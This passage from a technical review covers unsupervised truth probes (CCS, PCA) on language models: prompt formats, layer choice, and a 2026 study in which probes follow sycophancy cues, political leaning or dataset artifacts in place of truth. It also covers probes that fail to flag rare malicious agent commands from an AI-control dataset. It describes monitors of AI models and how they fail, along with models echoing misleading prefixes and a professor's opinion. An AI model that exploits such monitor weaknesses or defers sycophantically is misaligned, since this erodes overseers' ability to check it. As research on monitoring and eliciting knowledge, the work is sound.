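COPA's numbered options make this kind of interference easier. On Amazon, the label words are "negative" and "positive" in every pair. They differ strongly in sentiment, but always in the same way, so subtracting the group averages removes most of the difference. In COPA, "Choice 1" refers to a different option in each question, and that option can be the longer, more familiar or more unpleasant of the two. These properties switch between the choices irregularly from pair to pair, as truth does, so subtracting the averages doesn't remove them.

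Numbered options can still work. DBpedia's topic questions also use them, and in the "Banana" experiments by Farquhar and colleagues the right topic was the strongest feature in Chinchilla's activations. Topics such as companies and plants probably differ less in sentiment than COPA's options do. CCS also learned to answer COPA questions accurately with UnifiedQA, and Burns and colleagues used COPA to illustrate their method. The format seems to matter most when the options differ systematically in something other than correctness and the model represents truth weakly.

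The pairs could also be written in EntailmentBank's format. One of its questions asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight and offers December and June. The prompt then names one option, as in 'Answering the question with "(B) June" is', and ends in "correct" or "incorrect", so both texts in a pair concern the same option. If COPA used this format, a sentiment score of 2 or −2 would be the same for both texts in a pair, and the score's change in variance would fall from 8 to −8. Naming one of the two options at random would also balance the answers without labels.

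The label words could still interact with the option, for instance if "incorrect" affects the activations more after an unpleasant option. The format also does not guarantee a strong truth signal. RTE pairs also end in "correct" or "incorrect", but the CCS median there was 50 percent at the answer token and 57 percent at the full stop. PCA's second direction reached 68 percent on RTE at the answer token, compared with 49 percent for the first, so another feature may be masking the truth signal there too.

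## Choosing the layer and placing the label word

A probe can read any layer of a model, and the same contrast pairs can give very different results at different layers. The evidence mostly favours middle and later layers over the last one. But experimenters often find a good layer by checking accuracy against labels, which is impossible when the questions are unlabelled.

### Encoders and decoders

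The 2022 comparison included three kinds of model. GPT-J processes text from left to right. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which process text in both directions, so even the first word's activation can depend on an answer at the end. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine an encoder with a decoder that processes text from left to right and uses the encoder's activations.

With the combined models, the experimenter has to decide which part receives the candidate answer. Burns and colleagues used a different format for each place of reading:

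| Activations the probe reads | Encoder input | Decoder input | Where the two texts of a pair can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (T5, UnifiedQA) | question and answer | empty | at every token of the encoder |
| Decoder (T0) | question | answer | only in the decoder |

A probe on the encoder needs the answer to be in the encoder's input. If the encoder received only the question, its activations would be identical for both texts in a contrast pair, and their difference would be zero. In the decoder format, the encoder receives only the question, so the model can compare the question with the answer only in the decoder, close to the model's output.

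### A prefix of wrong answers

This difference may explain why a misleading prefix affected the two parts of UnifiedQA so differently. The prefix contained seven questions with absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was the US president in 1955. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Method on UnifiedQA | No prefix | Wrong-answer prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 80.4 | 70.9 |
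| CCS on the decoder | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| PCA on differences, encoder | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| Supervised ceiling, encoder | 89.8 | 90.1 |

Without the prefix, CCS did about equally well on the encoder and the decoder. With the prefix, the decoder probe's score dropped 7.5 points, almost as much as that of the model's own answers, while the encoder probe's score did not drop. Burns and colleagues concluded that intermediate layers are more robust than later ones and less tied to the output.

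It is less clear that the prefix made the model answer falsely, since a prefix of correct answers affected the outputs similarly. Burns and colleagues examined UnifiedQA's most likely output words on IMDb. The prefix made "positive" and "negative" less likely and numbers more likely, which they took as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers. But several answers in the prefix were numbers, and a prefix with correct numbers could have had the same effect.

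The pattern also did not hold for every encoder. In DeBERTa, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy by 3.1 points and the accuracy of the model's own answers by only 0.8.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) offer a possible reason for the robustness of earlier layers. They gave models solved examples with either correct or incorrect answers and decoded a prediction from each layer. The two kinds of example led to similar behaviour in the early layers, but the behaviour diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer. A probe that reads activations before that layer would not be affected by the wrong answers. This explanation fits UnifiedQA only partly, because correct and incorrect prefixes had similar effects even on that model's final output.

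### The label word in the middle of the prompt

Burns and colleagues normally put the label word last, where the model's own next-word prediction is most informative. To test whether CCS depends on this placement, they wrote a template that begins "The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment:" (or "negative") and then gives the review. They still read the last token, which was now part of the review.

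The test used 1,000 Amazon reviews and a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, without the fine-tuning used in the main comparison. CCS reached 93.7 percent, about the same as the fine-tuned model with the original templates. A method based on the model's outputs at the last token reached only 71.6 percent. So on this dataset, CCS needed neither a final label word nor an informative output. However, the test covered a single template on an easy task, and the result may not extend to questions that require more than recognizing sentiment.

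With this template, the choice of token would matter more in a left-to-right model. The text up to the label word is the same for every review, so the activation at "positive" would be the same in every x+. Mean normalization would set all of these activations to zero, leaving a probe nothing to learn from. Information about truth could appear only at later tokens, as the model processed the review. In an encoder such as DeBERTa, the activation at the label word can depend on the review that follows.

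### Why GPT-J did poorly

In the 2022 comparison, CCS was less accurate on GPT-J than on any of the other five models. GPT-J's left-to-right attention is unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-J also had the lowest supervised ceiling, and CCS fell slightly further below that ceiling on RoBERTa, which has bidirectional attention, than on GPT-J. Later left-to-right models, such as Llama-2-7b, did much better on some of the same tasks.

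The choice of the last layer probably contributed. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger added short suffixes after the label word. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse at GPT-J's last layer. Eight layers earlier in the 28-layer model, the suffixes hurt CCS less. They did not affect CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder at either depth.

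Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract features and then discards those not needed to predict the next token. The token after "positive" may depend on whether the label was right, while the token after "Mark for this question:" also depends on other things. An encoder has no such reason to discard information at its last layer, because its activations feed the decoder.

This cannot be the full explanation, because logistic regression still worked at GPT-J's last layer with the suffixes, so the information about truth was still there. A likely reason CCS failed is that truth had become weak relative to other features, as it seems to have been under the plain template on CommonClaim.

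Bashkansky and colleagues also investigated why CCS does poorly on left-to-right models. They improved its accuracy on these models by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen, and studied the effect of placing several solved examples before the question. They added early-exit baselines, which take the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Without these baselines, comparing a CCS probe at a middle layer with the model's final answer changes both the method and the layer. If the model's answer at that middle layer is as accurate as the probe, the gain comes from the layer and not from CCS.

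### Middle layers and late layers

Burns and colleagues found that CCS worked better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end. Roger's findings for UnifiedQA are consistent with this. The best results came from the encoder's last layer, which is the middle of the whole network because the decoder comes after it. In GPT-J, the middle layers were only very slightly better than the last when the prompt had no suffix.

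Farquhar and colleagues found that probe results on Chinchilla did not depend much on the layer, and that layer 30, which they used, was often a good choice. But when the prompt included Alice's opinion, the probes tracked her opinion at every layer tested. If the template introduces a strong distraction, moving the probe to another layer may not help.

Laurito and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that their probes were most accurate between 50 and 90 percent of the way through the model, so they chose layer 24 of Mistral-7B, at 75 percent. Layer 30 of Chinchilla is outside that range, at 38 percent. No single relative depth seems to suit every model.

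Supervised probes can show where truth is readable. *DePass* (2025) trained such probes on Llama and Qwen models and found that accuracy rose with depth, often passing 90 percent in the middle-to-late layers. Higher supervised accuracy does not mean that an unsupervised probe will also improve, as GPT-J's last layer shows.

High accuracy on one kind of statement can also make a layer look better than it is. Poulis and colleagues trained supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for simple statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes classified similar statements almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Of the two truth directions described earlier, the one that flips under negation probably dominated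 the early layers.

Picking the better labelling separately for the negated statements would hide this problem by turning an AUROC near 0 into one near 1.

### Choosing a layer with labels

Many papers on unsupervised probes use labels to choose which layers to probe. Laurito and colleagues used labels to choose a range of layers, while Canavan and colleagues and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used them to choose the single layers they reported. Burns and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by using the last layer and all templates.

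Recent work on supervised probes is more open about using labels to choose the layer, since it needs labels anyway. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) picks the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, counting from zero. For each model and dataset, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error on a labelled calibration set. It does not use the test data to make this choice.

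Picking the best layer on the test questions inflates the reported accuracy, partly because a layer can score highest by luck. Suppose the probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and the test has 400 questions. If the probes' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 75 percent on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller.

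The other effect can be much larger, and testing on more questions does not reduce it. Suppose an unsupervised probe finds truth at three of the 32 layers, with 85 percent accuracy, and an unrelated feature at the other 29, with 50 percent accuracy. The best layer gives 85 percent, but someone without labels could not identify it and would get 53 percent on average by picking a layer at random.

Choosing the template and token by accuracy adds to the problem. With 32 layers, two tokens and nine templates, there are 576 settings, so choosing among them can use up to about nine bits of information from the labels, compared with only one bit for deciding which side of a probe means "true".

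A more defensible approach is to choose the layer using easy questions with known answers, then use that layer on the hard ones. EleutherAI did this for VINC-S with a rule from the paper on quirky language models. The rule selects the earliest layer where AUROC, minus the 0.5 expected by chance, reaches 95 percent of its maximum on validation data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88. At the selected layers, nearly all versions of VINC-S worked well as long as they included the variance term at full weight. The versions differed more clearly in averages over all layers, so on this benchmark the exact formula mattered less when the layer was good.

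The approach assumes that the same layer suits both sets of questions. It also requires some labels, so the full procedure is no longer unsupervised.

### Choosing by loss or by agreement

The CCS loss is the obvious criterion for choosing a layer without labels, but it has worked poorly. Burns and colleagues used it to choose the UnifiedQA encoder, but the decoder was more accurate in tests by Fry and colleagues. On Levinstein and Herrmann's negation pairs, the layer with the lowest loss was the most accurate of the three, but the probe's accuracy there was still close to chance.

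One reason is that the loss depends on the scale of the activations and on how strongly a feature varies, whether or not that feature is truth. The next table compares three hypothetical layers. The loss is calculated without noise, for a θ of length one. The accuracy assumes noise in the differences. All activations at layer B are twice as large as at layer A, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2 at layer B and 1 at layers A and C.

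| Layer | Strongest feature | Scores of the two texts | CCS loss | Bimodal ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | truth | 1 and −1 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 98% |
| B | truth | 2 and −2 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 98% |
| C | Alice's opinion | 1.5 and −1.5 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 50% |

Layer B has a much lower loss than layer A, but its probe is no more accurate. If the experimenter rescales the activations so that A and B match, layer C has the lowest loss and the probe follows Alice.

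The bimodal ratio comes from the bimodal search of Burns and colleagues, who used it to choose directions rather than layers. It is the variance of the differences below zero plus the variance of those above zero, divided by the total variance. Two tight groups far apart give a low ratio, while a single bell curve gives 0.73. The ratio is close to the criterion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, but its groups come from the probe instead of from labels. Scale does not affect the ratio, so A and B score the same, but layer C still scores better.

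Another possible criterion for choosing a layer is whether probes trained from different random starts agree. If they give the same answers at one layer and conflicting answers at another, the first layer at least gives reproducible results. Roger compared ten starts and found that CCS settled on roughly the same direction each time, at least on datasets where it was accurate. He considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 quite high. Two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

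Probes trained from different random starts can give the same result and still be wrong. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the CCS probes on Chinchilla consistently picked up that opinion instead of splitting between features. Choosing the setup with the most consistent results would have favoured that template over the "Banana" one. On EntailmentBank in Llama-2-7b, it would have favoured the answer token over the full stop, because results at the full stop varied much more between starts, even though their median accuracy was higher.

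Agreement also does not mean that CCS has found the only good direction. Roger trained a series of probes, each constrained to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly, with an especially small drop on UnifiedQA. A CCS co-author replied that this matters little if the 20 probes sort statements into true and false in roughly the same way. This is fair for questions like those in the datasets. But the probes might disagree on harder questions or in prompts that include a misleading opinion, and their agreement on the original questions would not show which one to trust.

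## Arithmetic problems with a competing feature: a 2026 test

Words like "Banana" show how a probe can fail, but not how often it would fail on data someone might actually want to classify. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on three problems they expect in real datasets:

- Another feature may be more salient to the model than truth, and people may not notice it.
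- The training set may be imbalanced, since nobody knows the correct answers.
- Some questions may be too hard or too ambiguous for the model, in which case a good method should give an uncertain score.

None of the methods dealt reliably with any of the three.

### How the team built the pairs

In the test setting, the experimenter has unlabeled hard questions, labeled questions that are much easier, and a pretrained model with no further training. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The main dataset combined school-level maths word problems from GSM8K with solutions written by language models. The team kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem.

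In the experiments with a competing feature, the prompt contains the problem, both solutions, and "Claim: Response 1 more correct than Response 2", followed by a question about whether the claim is true or false. It ends with "I think this claim is". Adding "True" gives x+ and "False" gives x-. The team read the last token's activation and applied mean normalization.

They read the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K. This favours CCS on GSM8K but may not suit the other datasets, so the choice of layer could cause some of the failures there.

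*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* argues that a method is not fully unsupervised if someone had to know the facts to write its pairs. Adding "True" and "False" to the same claim doesn't require that knowledge, but choosing one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem does. In unfiltered data, both solutions might be wrong, and it would often be unclear whether one was "more correct" than the other.

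### A professor, exclamation marks and the past tense

The team added one feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution, so that it carried no information about which solution was correct.

| Feature | Change to the prompt | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | a professor's answer matches one solution | a drop of more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | one solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | less than 5 points |
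| Tense | one solution is in the past or future tense | less than 2 points |

The professor plays the same role as Alice did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. A probe that always agreed with the professor would score about 50 percent.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. The structure of the pairs may explain this. If the professor's answer matches Response 1, "True" agrees with the professor and "False" disagrees. The tense of Response 1 creates no comparable difference between the two words.

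But a probe that follows the professor may still track the model's best estimate of the truth. The model has to evaluate the solutions without writing out any reasoning. When the evaluation is inconclusive, a professor's answer is reasonable evidence, and no single prompt shows that this professor is wrong half the time.

### Asking for one feature and getting another

Two other datasets already contained competing features, and the team named the one it wanted in the prompt. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, labeled for properties such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

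For LIAR, one prompt claims that the statement is factually correct and the other that it is politically left-wing. Both end with "I think this claim is", so the two texts in each pair again differ only in whether "True" or "False" follows.

| Dataset | Feature named in the prompt | Feature most methods followed | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | political leaning | political leaning | none |
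| LIAR | factual correctness | political leaning | ensembles of PCA directions |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | toxicity | none reported |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity, at least about as much as explicitness | bootstrapped prompting |

The factual prompt could have had the intended effect on the activations without changing what the probe found. Suppose that under the political prompt, leaning contributes ±5 to the difference between x+ and x- and correctness contributes ±1. Under the factual prompt, leaning falls to ±3 and correctness rises to ±2, as intended. But leaning then has a variance of 9 and correctness only 4, so PCA still returns leaning.

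Another possibility is that Llama 3.1 8B hasn't learned whether many of the political statements are true. That would make the truth signal weak even for a probe trained with labels.

### Methods without activation pairs

The comparison also included prompting methods, which use the model's output instead of its activations. Zero-shot prompting scores a claim by how much more probability the model assigns to "True" than to "False" as the next word. Bootstrapped prompting starts with the model's predictions, puts some of them into the prompt as solved examples, and repeats this with the new predictions. Neither method involves contrast pairs, mean normalization or a choice of layer.

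On LIAR, the prompting methods also followed political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. A probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing two numbers, did too. The failure therefore extends beyond contrast pairs and unsupervised methods. Changing the normalization might help a probe, but it could not fix the prompting methods.

The results on Civil Comments are less clear. Bootstrapped prompting avoided the problem, which suggests that the model could distinguish the two properties but the probes did not. However, the other prompting methods did not avoid it, so the solved examples may explain why bootstrapped prompting worked. The team did not test methods that fine-tune the model.

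### Training on only correct or only incorrect solutions

In the imbalance experiments on GSM8K, each prompt contained one solution, and the team varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent. They measured AUROC, which does not depend on where the classification threshold is set.

CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, but with only incorrect solutions they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. The calculation for mean normalization predicts equal damage in both cases.

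In a summary of the study, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, the team gives a mathematical reason to expect failure. Suppose every solution is correct. After mean normalization, the true texts and the false texts both have an average activation of zero. Let z+ and z- be a linear probe's scores for the two texts, including its offset b, and let ℓ be a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so

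E[ℓ(z+)] + E[ℓ(−z-)] ≥ ℓ(b) + ℓ(−b) ≥ 2ℓ(0)

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Even with labels, training cannot do better than that.

However, this argument does not apply to the unsupervised probes, because the CCS loss is not convex and PCA can still use any variation in the strength of the truth signal.

This could explain why only the correct solutions did harm, if the truth signal varies more among incorrect ones. Suppose correct solutions have a truth difference of 1.5 or 2.5, equally often. Half of the incorrect ones have an obvious error and a difference of −3, and the other half have an error the model misses and a difference of +1. Suppose also that an unrelated feature has a variance of 2.

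| Training solutions | Average truth difference | Variance along the truth axis | Direction PCA finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| half correct | 0.5 | 4.4 | truth |
| only incorrect | −1 | 4 | truth |
| only correct | 2 | 0.25 | unrelated feature |

This matches the observed pattern, but nobody has measured whether the truth signal varies more among incorrect solutions. The solutions are labeled, so this would be simple to measure.

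### Rare malicious commands

The second imbalance test was closer to real use. It used sequences of ten computer commands from Ctrl-Z, a study of methods for controlling AI agents. The malicious sequences downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The prompt was a question about whether a sequence was suspicious, with "Yes" and "No" as the label words. Safe sequences made up 50, 99 or 100 percent of the training set.

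When 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe, only the probe trained on labelled number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. This probe never trains on the commands, so imbalance in them does not affect it.

Unlike the results for incorrect maths solutions, this result fits the earlier calculation. When 99 percent of the examples are safe, the variance due to truth in the two-axis example falls from 4 to 0.16. But unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues partly blame on salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would barely separate them.

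The dataset also contains a shortcut. At least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences came from a weaker language model, while none of the malicious sequences contained such a command. A probe that detected only those commands would rank 58 percent of the safe sequences above every malicious one and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of

0.58 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.79

A score near 0.8 on this dataset would therefore be weak evidence that a probe detects malice. The shortcut alone could not produce 0.87.

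### Questions without a correct answer

The third challenge used Llama 3.1 70B and mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

The team measured this with a ratio they call relative confidence. Let G be the scores for the maths solutions, P the scores for the political claims, and μG and μP their averages:

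relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

The denominator is the variance of all scores when the two datasets have equal weight, so the ratio is the share of that variance that comes from differences among the maths scores. Three cases show how the ratio behaves.

| What the method does | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is uncertain only about politics | 2 and −2 | 0 | 100% |
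| Is equally confident about both | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 | 50% |
| Separates maths from politics | 4 and 2 | −2 and −4 | 5% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but no unsupervised method reached a relative confidence of 60 percent, and neither did the probe trained on easy questions. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct. CCS separated the examples by the dataset they came from.

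The CCS result may have occurred because "True" and "False" affect the activations more after a maths solution than after a political opinion. That would leave the same kind of difference after normalization as "Banana" and "Shed" did. Cluster normalization might remove it, because maths and politics should form obvious clusters, but the team tried that method only on the professor problems.

Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing schoolwork with politics is unrealistic. Separating the two datasets may be a smaller risk in practice than the overconfidence of bootstrapped prompting.

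### Two attempted remedies

Both remedies left the pairs and prompts unchanged. One used easy labelled questions to steer an unsupervised probe. The team trained the probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on number comparisons. On LIAR, the probe still followed political leaning.

The other remedy was to combine many probes in the hope that at least one tracked truth. The team used 128 or 256 probes, with either random directions or the leading PCA directions, and summed their weighted scores. They tried two ways of setting the weights.

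Consensus weighting needs no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it does not favour truth over other features. If political leaning dominates the scores of most random probes, aligning the probes reinforces political leaning.

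The second way uses the easy questions. A probe's weight is proportional to

exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

where the AUROC comes from the number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.9 there gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. In an ensemble of 128 where the other 127 are at chance, it gets 30 percent of the total weight. The formula also nearly eliminates a probe with an AUROC of 0.1, although reversing its sign would give 0.9, so the orientation of each probe matters.

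Only ensembles of PCA directions avoided political leaning on LIAR when the prompt asked for factual correctness. They did not solve the same problem on Civil Comments, possibly because number comparisons involve neither toxicity nor sexual content and so provide little basis for choosing between the two.

The team also rescaled the probes to equal variance on the training set, to keep the most variable directions from dominating. This made the ensembles worse on the professor problems. If truth lies along one of 128 PCA directions, rescaling under consensus weighting leaves it with only 1/128 of the variance in the combined score, and the other directions outweigh it.

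Weighting by easy questions also requires that the competing feature does not predict the right answer on them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that fitting a probe cannot distinguish the answer prescribed by the context from the true answer if the two always match in the data used. Similarly, if the professor were always right on the easy maths problems, a probe for the professor's opinion would get as much weight as a probe for truth, so the easy set would need to include problems the professor gets wrong.
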